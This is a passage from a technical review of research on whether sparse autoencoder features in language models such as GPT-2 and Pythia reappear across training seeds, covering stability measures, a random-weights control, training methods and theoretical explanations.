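To see which group matters more, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed the activations of random samples of latents from each, then measured the fall in explained variance and the change in GPT-2's next-token loss.

Stable features are active on about 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on about 0.18%, so removing equal numbers of each would be an unfair comparison. The experiment therefore removed four unstable features for every stable one. The difference in frequency alone would justify a ratio of about 2.4, but some stable features also reach much higher activations.

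Removing the unstable features changed explained variance slightly and raised the loss modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable features worsened both measures substantially more. This is good evidence that stable features contain more of the information the model uses to process ordinary text.

Unstable features may still matter. A latent that detects part of a rare surname could matter a lot on the few tokens where it is active but barely change an average over all tokens. Many weak features could also matter together. The masking test covers some of this joint effect because it removes many unstable features at once, but it measures only what those latents add to one SAE's reconstruction. Stable features can write in the same directions, so the test doesn't show how much GPT-2 relies on those directions. When Gerasimov and colleagues tuned a dictionary built from highly reproducible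 features, some features drifted towards lower reappearance probabilities, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

A few latents can also be both unstable and very damaging to remove. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much the loss rose when they zeroed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, again with a decoder cut-off of 0.7, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random. The top-ranked latents were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in seven of the ten models they tested.

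They trace this to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of them, 97% of the variation in GPT-2's middle-layer activations lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Different seeds lead to different sets of latents. Zeroing one latent in such a set leaves components of the remaining latents uncancelled, which causes most of the damage and makes the zeroed latent look important.

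Latents of this kind make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, 77.5% of the new top 50 in GPT-2 had a match in another run. This agrees with the finding that stable features matter more on average, but because the correlation is weak, a latent's importance is a poor guide to whether it will return.

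The dominant direction was probably much less prominent in the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Their SAEs explained 89% of the variance, while Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% despite having fewer latents and much less training text, because a single huge direction is easy to reconstruct. The masking result may therefore not apply to SAEs trained on activations where that direction dominates.

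### Spelling and phrases

The unstable features respond mostly to how words look. Typical explanations include the substring "wr" at the start of words and surnames beginning with "Hart". Stable features more often respond to the function of words in a sentence. Examples include reflexive pronouns and phrases that express purpose, such as "so as to".

Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write and score the explanations. They then counted how often certain words appeared in explanations with a detection score above 0.7:

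| Word in the explanation | Feature returns in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Much of the change is between features that almost never return and those that return only slightly more often. Explanations of features that return in 5% to 10% of runs mention phrases five times as often as explanations of those that return in fewer than 5%. The 5% to 10% group contains only 220 features, but the difference is far larger than its margin of error.

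The wording of an explanation is enough to predict stability fairly well. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 fifty explanations from each group, labelled 0 or 1 with no hint of what the labels meant, and asked it to label 100 new ones. It got 88% right, where guessing would give 50%. The test set was small. Stable features can also still concern spelling, as the 11.3% in the table shows.

Stable features also had better detection scores, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable features. The difference was smaller at a threshold of 0.7, which about 77% of stable features exceeded (6,547 of roughly 8,550), compared with about 64% of unstable ones (at least 1,020 of roughly 1,600). Most unstable features are therefore reasonably easy to describe, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that many latents with no counterpart have good explanations.

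Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that how often a feature is active explains little about whether it returns. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M and compared stable latents, which had a match in both of the other runs, with unstable latents, which had a match in neither. When one latent of each kind was picked at random, the stable one was active more often 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. In GPT-2 the figure was 49%. The study excluded latents that were almost never active, so extremely rare features could still be unstable because the SAE has too few examples to learn from.

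### A region that returns without its individual directions

The decoder vectors of unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly a set of vectors uses them. It starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which describe how strongly the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and

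effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) explains that effective rank is close to 1 when a single direction dominates and equals the number of dimensions when the set uses them all equally. Three directions with proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 2.2.

GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 (65% of 768), and those that returned in at most 1% of runs had one of about 450 (59%). Stable features reached about 620 (80% to 81%). Gerasimov and colleagues compared samples of equal size, because a larger set of vectors can fill more dimensions. The unstable features therefore occupy a smaller but still large region, which must overlap heavily with that of the stable features because the two ranks add up to far more than 768.

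The same region also appears in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions along which one SAE's unstable decoder vectors lie and measured how much of another SAE's unstable vectors those directions capture. Averaged over all pairs of the 96 SAEs, the first SAE's directions captured nearly as much as the second SAE's own. This comparison alone isn't decisive, because a large enough region would capture much of almost any set of vectors.

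In a second, more convincing test, they trained a linear classifier to predict from a latent's decoder vector alone whether the latent was unstable. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct with the share of unstable latents it finds, was about 0.73 for latents that never returned and 0.67 for those that returned in at most 10% of runs. Calling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore have a characteristic location that is much the same in every run.

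Gerasimov and colleagues infer that SAEs trained with different seeds often find the same region but different directions within it, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. They obtained the same pattern in synthetic data whose true features they had chosen. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model, and they leave open where the region comes from. Attention is one candidate, since *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that attention outputs also have a low effective rank.

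Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a latent's stability was how crowded it was, measured as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents returned more often, and crowding alone ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded area seems to leave more freedom to divide it up differently. The result also seems to conflict with the account above, but both can be true. Effective rank describes a whole group of vectors, and about 1,600 of them have plenty of room to stay far apart in several hundred dimensions.

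Some evidence from image models also suggests that two dictionaries can share a region without being interchangeable. If a second SAE only divides the region differently, several of its latents together might have the same effect as one latent from the first. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by taking latents without a close match and fitting a weighted sum of the contributions from all the second SAE's latents. Each of three settings had between 544 and 2,048 such cases, and in at most 11 of them did removing the weighted sum have nearly the same effect as removing the original latent. Li's SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty on image models, so this is only indirect evidence about TopK SAEs on GPT-2. A fixed weighted sum may also fail where latents cover the same region but are active on different inputs.

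### Whether a returning latent does the same job

A reappearance probability based on decoder vectors measures how often a direction returns when training is repeated. The matching latent could still activate on different inputs, because its encoder determines when it activates.

In Pythia 70M, this was rarely a problem. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of each stable latent with those of its match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair then reached a cosine similarity of 0.7, so matches above the cut-off are very unlikely to be coincidences.

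Li tested whether matched latents also have the same effect. In two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed a latent from one SAE, separately removed its best match from another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of all matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

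Those figures include many pairs that point in quite different directions. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings, and no other pairs passed. So even a strict matching rule matches some latents whose effects differ noticeably. The loose rule behind the GPT-2 figures could match more of them, but finding out how many would require a similar test on a language model.

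### GPT-2 with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights to check whether features return only because every SAE receives the same text. They call this a dead-salmon control, after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the term means running a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still getting an explanation.

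The stable group collapsed in the random network, and most features became unstable over a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Explanations of the latents could still get high detection scores, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues had found in Pythia models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Retraining therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores would not have revealed.

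The sharp drop in stable features in the random network is strong evidence that they depend on what GPT-2 learned in training. A random network still passes on information about which tokens it received, so many stable features should have remained if they were only regularities of the text. The control can't show that GPT-2 uses each of these features, because training could also create prominent directions that later layers ignore.

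The abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for the machine-learning conference ICML recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The evidence from the random network supports using it as a null check, to catch results that would appear even without a trained model. The case for using it as a faithfulness filter is weaker. Stable features matter more as a group, but finding out whether a particular one affects GPT-2's behaviour still requires intervening on it.

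## Training choices that change reproducibility

Different training choices can make two runs agree far more than they did in EleutherAI's main experiment, so part of the seed dependence comes from the training method rather than the language model. But no method has eliminated it on real activations, and the gains usually come with drawbacks such as worse reconstruction, a much smaller dictionary or more computation. Two runs can also agree on the wrong features, and only some of the studies check for that.

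### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) gave the most optimistic reply to Paulo and Belrose in *Position*. They argue that researchers should make consistency across runs a goal of SAE training and report it routinely. Without that consistency, researchers have to explain thousands of latents again for each new SAE, and other groups can't easily replicate circuits built from those latents.

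They measure consistency with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It pairs the decoder vectors of two dictionaries one to one and averages the size of their cosine similarities, ignoring sign:

PW-MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

Here aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries, n is the number of latents in each, and π is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of Pythia 160M's residual-stream activations, had a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is not a typical result.

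This score is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the score is an average and the 42% is the share of latents that pass a test. If 42% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other 58% had 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, which PW-MCC doesn't use.

The real distribution was less extreme than this example. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Since the average was 0.80, at least close to half of all pairs must have been above 0.7. The definitions don't explain the whole difference. In EleutherAI's experiment, even the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed averaged only 0.72, so the overall average must have been lower. Song and colleagues' SAEs probably did agree more. They had half as many latents and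 came from a different part of the model, and the researchers had picked their settings for high agreement.

Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates correctness by generating data from a dictionary they had chosen, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. TopK SAEs with exactly 16 latents recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Agreement between runs settled at values similar to these.

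That test gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct k, but nobody knows either value for a real model. With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was still 0.95, but agreement fell to 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs settled on different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. A score of 0.80 on Pythia could therefore come from a dictionary that contains the right features but has too many latents, though the score alone can't confirm this.

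### What stability costs in reconstruction

Researchers disagree about which sparsity rule is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* and mention that it may be partly explained by the SAEs having different numbers of dead latents, which are never active. Song and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their ReLU SAEs had more latents that were almost never active, and these lowered the average agreement.

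Gerasimov and colleagues compared several sparsity rules on the same layer of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents for each. As before, a feature counts as stable if it appears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it appears in at most 5%.

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
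| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but it left 16.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. More active latents narrow that gap slowly. Even with 91 active latents, the ReLU SAE reconstructed slightly worse than TopK with 32. A researcher who wants ReLU's stability therefore has to accept worse reconstruction, less sparsity or both.

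JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable features as TopK and explained as much variance, though it used 93 active latents to TopK's 80. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, was slightly less accurate but much more stable.

ReLU's advantage may be partly due to how Gerasimov and colleagues count stable latents. They look for each latent's nearest neighbour in another run, so if a dictionary contains five copies of one direction, all five can match the same latent and count as stable. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found such duplicates in several types of SAE, with ReLU SAEs among the worst affected.

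Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing how the loss measures reconstruction error. The usual squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary little, and they suspected that many unstable features lie there. They replaced it with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ describes how the activations vary in each direction, λ is a small constant for numerical stability, and α runs from 0 to 1. The loss is the ordinary squared error when α is 0, and larger values give more weight to directions with little variation. Raising α could reduce instability, but explained variance became much worse. Some of that loss is built in, because explained variance itself gives little weight to the directions that the new loss favours.

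### Longer training and more data

If two runs disagree because neither has finished training, longer training should help. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already between 8% and 10% at one billion tokens, so the last nine billion made little or no difference. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore seems to help features that already return fairly often but do little for those that almost never return.

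In Pythia 70M, k affected stability more than training length did. Lim and colleagues counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128. With k = 256, almost none were stable at any training length. That k is half the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream, so the SAE was hardly sparse.

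Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a match in the reference rose steadily:

| Sparsity rule | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
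|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |

The SAEs' performance scores changed much less. Loss recovered, for example, measures how well the model still predicts text with the reconstruction in place, where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as zeroing the activations. On Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984 or 0.987, depending on k, while the references scored 0.989 and 0.991. But in the matching test for that model, only 1.1% of latents at 5 million tokens had a strict match. Explanation scores didn't rise consistently with more data either. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same scores while sharing very few latents, so good scores are not evidence that the latents are reproducible.

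The percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, so the SAEs may have shared a seed, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs converge on the same dictionary as the amount of data grows, but the proof assumes that a unique best dictionary exists and that training finds it.

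### Penalties, ordering and better activations

Other methods add constraints that change what the SAE learns. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The decoder columns have a fixed length of one, so the penalty affects only the encoder, where it shrinks the rows of latents that contribute little. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the proportion of surviving latents found in all three runs under the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35% with the penalty.

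But with k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The number of strictly shared latents therefore rose much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. By the looser decoder-only test, the percentage of shared latents rose from just under 10% to about 50%, but their number may have fallen from as many as 1,600 to about 850. Jedryszek and Crook, who wrote the paper, suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, though they didn't train one. Their ordinary SAEs also shared unusually few latents, given that Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable in a version of the same model.

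Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the latents in a fixed order. Their ordered SAE builds on the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct activations with several nested portions of its dictionary as well as with the whole. The ordered version does this for every possible cut-off:

loss = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

where x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents alone and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that cut-off. The first latent contributes to every one of these reconstructions and the last to only one, so training pushes the most useful features to the front.

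The matching methods ignore order, so storing the same features in the same positions can't raise agreement by itself. Any gain has to come from the extra demands on the early latents, and the gain did appear roughly there. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early part of the ordered SAE's dictionary agreed better across seeds than that of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen cut-offs. The advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE agreed less than the Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAE also reconstructed slightly less well, so Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs at points in training where their losses were similar.

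Choi and colleagues identify the encoder as a cause of the problem. An ordinary encoder computes all the latent activations in a single step, and these may not be the best ones for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the decoder to fit these imperfect values. In a test on synthetic data, they kept a trained ReLU SAE's dictionary fixed and solved for the activations separately, which raised the activations' correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98.

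Their method, ConSDL, does without an encoder. For each activation vector x, it searches for the non-negative latent activations z that minimize

½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with the dictionary D and the offset d held fixed. It then recalculates the non-zero activations without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

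Across two language models and two image models, ConSDL's matched decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six other kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between the latent activations was 13.3% higher than with the best alternative. The search makes training require more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested only small models with 768-dimensional activations.

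### Combining runs, or starting them in the same place

Researchers can also combine several runs instead of improving a single one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and measured how often each remaining feature recurred. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it for about two million more tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, had far fewer unstable features and scored slightly higher on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818). An SAE built from the least reproducible features reconstructed activations worse than one trained from random weights for the same two million tokens.

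This method requires training several SAEs first, although a fairly small number was enough. The stability is also high largely because Gerasimov and colleagues selected features that recurred across runs. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary made mostly of reproducible features can reconstruct activations well. Researchers who can train only one SAE might instead predict which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues combined six measurements from a single dictionary, and the combination ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time.

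In 2025, Gadgil and colleagues proposed simpler ways to combine SAEs, including joining the dictionaries from several runs into one. The combined dictionary is less likely to miss a feature that only some runs find, but it also keeps the unstable latents. Cho and colleagues instead trained their 2025 FaithfulSAE on text written by the language model itself, because outside text may contain material unlike anything the model learned from. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the result as better stability across seeds.

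Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced for image models in 2025, show that high agreement can be misleading. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of representative data points, which a clustering algorithm chooses in advance. A relaxed version allows small departures. Fel and colleagues reported much more stable dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung found that the clustering gave every run the same starting decoder, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began. On Pythia 160M it stayed at zero throughout training, which is no evidence that independent runs would converge. When they gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the average cosine distance between nearest latents was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore appeared to slow convergence.

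Brzozowski and Chung also found that the measurement can make unrelated latents look similar if the mean activation isn't subtracted first. If activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, vectors near their average also point roughly that way. The cluster centres for Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero after the mean was subtracted.

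### Agreement on the wrong features

A training constraint can make runs agree on the same features even if the model doesn't use those features. Fixing the starting weights is an obvious example, but a penalty or an ordering rule could also favour one dictionary among many for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Agreement between runs is evidence that the features are correct only if other evidence links the two.

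Synthetic data provides the clearest check, and the results are mixed. Song and colleagues described PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery, because in their tests the runs agreed with the true dictionary at least about as well as with each other. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. Ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true dictionary, because the runs shared some of their mistakes. Ordered SAEs scored 0.66 with each other and 0.81 with the true dictionary, so the agreement scores alone would have greatly understated the improvement.

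Choi and colleagues compared seven methods in 16 synthetic settings and found a correlation of 0.90 between decoder agreement and recovery of the true dictionary. They caution that agreement doesn't establish recovery, and their experiments on real activations show that it can be misleading. Removing ConSDL's penalty on similar latents raised agreement on the image model CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also increased the number of duplicates in the dictionary from one to 5,564.

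Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so checks on real models are less direct. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a vector similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. This supports the idea that similar vectors represent similar things, but two runs could still make the same mistake.

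*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests latents by steering, which adds a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, and judges whether the text moves towards the expected concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the weight penalty. However, that comparison excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE because they had no valid explanation, while all 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. Counting the excluded latents as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement to the penalty removing weakly used or redundant latents, which could have interfered with steering. The surviving latents' decoder vectors overlapped about as much as those of the ordinary SAE, so less overlap can't explain the improvement.

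Li's removal tests on image models compare the effects of matched latents most directly. They also suggest that the usual cut-off of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Li expresses the difference between what two latents add to a layer, relative to the squared size of the first one's contribution, as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across the image, and r is the relative size of those activations. Even with perfectly matching activations (ρ = 1) and the most favourable r, the difference can't fall below 1 − c². For a pair with c = 0.7 that is 0.51, twice the 0.25 that Li allows. Whether a pair met this limit at the layer predicted its result in the removal test for all but 1.3% of pairs at most. When Li looked for cosine cut-offs that would predict the result, the best value for decoder vectors was 0.96.

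## Why two runs can find different features

There are four main explanations for why runs with different seeds find different features. Training may stop at different solutions, some worse than others. The dictionary may be too small, so each run learns a different part of a larger set of features. Several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well. Or two runs may divide the same concepts at different levels of detail. More than one of these can be true, but they have very different implications for whether a latent is one of the model's own units.

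### Training that stops at different solutions

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest level. In a bowl, the midpoint between two equally low points is never higher than they are. An SAE's loss isn't convex, because the midpoint can be higher. If latents 5 and 900 of a trained SAE swap places, the loss stays the same. But averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy makes those two latents identical, which usually makes the reconstruction worse.

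Those two solutions differ only in the order of their latents, which the matching methods ignore. But a non-convex loss can also have local optima that contain different latents, and the starting weights then determine which one training reaches. If this is the main reason runs disagree, then some of them must have missed the best dictionary, but we still don't know whether there is a single best one.

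*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty and, in place of an encoder, the best possible latent activations for every activation vector. For N data points, the training problem can be rewritten as a convex one, which has no bad local optima, if the dictionary has at least N(N+1)/2 latents. That would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents for the 8 billion tokens in EleutherAI's experiment. One of the best solutions at that width gives every data point its own latent, so the SAE could reach an optimum without explaining anything about the data.

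Synthetic data provides good evidence that training misses better solutions. In a test by Wang and colleagues with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the true dictionary was almost certainly the only one that could fit the data exactly. Ordinary SAEs still agreed poorly with each other and with the true dictionary. Their reconstruction error was 0.026, compared with 0.007 for the ordered SAEs.

The encoder can cause the same problem. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Pairs of TopK SAEs had an average decoder similarity of 0.61. This rose to 0.94 when the latents could take negative values, and to almost 1 with an added penalty on overlapping directions and an encoder that refines its output in five steps. The first improvement is partly due to the test data, which used each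 direction with both positive and negative coefficients. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent each such direction, so its dictionary had about half the entries it needed.

On real activations from Pythia 160M, the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction of the four versions Nelson and colleagues tried but the lowest agreement, at 0.80 compared with 0.81 for ordinary TopK. They take this to mean that the remaining obstacle is optimization. The result would also be consistent with real activations having no unique sparse dictionary, in which case better reconstruction wouldn't necessarily make two runs agree more.

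They also compared which latents were active on each token, which decoder comparisons don't measure. After matching the latents of two TopK runs on Pythia, they found that, on average, only 40% of the latents active in either run on a given token were active in both, even though the decoders had an average similarity of 0.81. Two runs can therefore learn fairly similar directions and still have quite different sets of latents active on the same token.

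### A dictionary that is too small

If the model has more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs can learn different subsets of those features. Disagreement between the runs would then show that each dictionary is incomplete, but every unmatched latent could still be one of the model's own features. Larger dictionaries or more runs should eventually find the missing features.

Leask and colleagues showed that small SAEs miss information, using a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, so it has to replace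 the corresponding latents instead of being added to them.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so decoder similarity served as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a larger SAE's latent to a smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction if the smaller SAE had no latent whose similarity to it exceeded 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no such counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where it was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise for the larger SAE.

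Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the overlapping groups. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. This is strong evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, but the experiment compared SAEs of different sizes rather than runs with different seeds. Stitching together two runs of the same size would test the explanation more directly. An unmatched latent that improved the other run's reconstruction would be a feature that run had missed, while one that worsened it would be a different way of describing information the run already captured.

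This explanation fits the evidence on seeds only if some features are much easier to learn than others, with a common core that nearly every run finds and a very long list of others. If every run drew its latents at random from one list of equally likely features, a 42% overlap between dictionaries of 32,768 latents would imply a list of about 78,000 features (32,768 / 0.42), and doubling the dictionary size would double the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found instead that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

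Later results on dictionary size are mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs of three sizes:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
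| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

In all three models, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of unstable features at the earliest layer tested and a larger share at the latest. The early-layer results are consistent with the smaller dictionaries having too few latents. At layer 4 of GPT-2, as the dictionary quadrupled, the number of stable features rose from about 5,600 to 25,400, while unstable ones rose only from about 3,600 to 5,800. At the later layers, extra latents made the dictionary less reproducible, which a shortage of latents can't easily explain.

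### Several dictionaries that fit equally well

Two dictionaries can also have no directions in common even when neither is missing anything. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane, and dictionary A has three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point lies between two neighbouring directions or on one of them, so two latents with non-negative activations are enough to rebuild it. Rotating these directions by 60 degrees gives dictionary B, with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which can rebuild every point in the same way.

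Take a point at 30 degrees, at distance 1 from the centre:

- Dictionary A rebuilds it with 1.15 of the direction at 0 degrees and 0.58 of the one at 120.
- Dictionary B rebuilds it with 1.15 of the direction at 60 degrees and 0.58 of the one at 300.

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. But the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the dictionaries count as sharing no features. If this is why SAEs disagree, the individual latents are partly arbitrary. The runs would share the plane, and the question of which dictionary contains the model's own features would have no answer.

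The 60-degree rotation is the worst case. A cosine of 0.7 allows angles up to about 45 degrees, so the dictionaries would still match about three-quarters of the time if the rotation were random. In regions with more dimensions, two dictionaries can fail to match in many more ways.

The example also suggests why an L1 penalty might make runs agree more than TopK does. Suppose most of the points lay close to 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Both dictionaries would still fit perfectly under TopK with k = 2. But A can rebuild a point at exactly 0 degrees with a single activation of 1, while B needs two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is twice as high for B. The L1 penalty can therefore favor A when TopK favors neither. If the points were spread evenly around the circle, the L1 penalty wouldn't favor either dictionary.

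### When a sparse description is unique

The classical theory of sparse coding gives a condition that rules out such ties. It uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. If at most k latents are active at a time, the condition is

spark(D) > 2k

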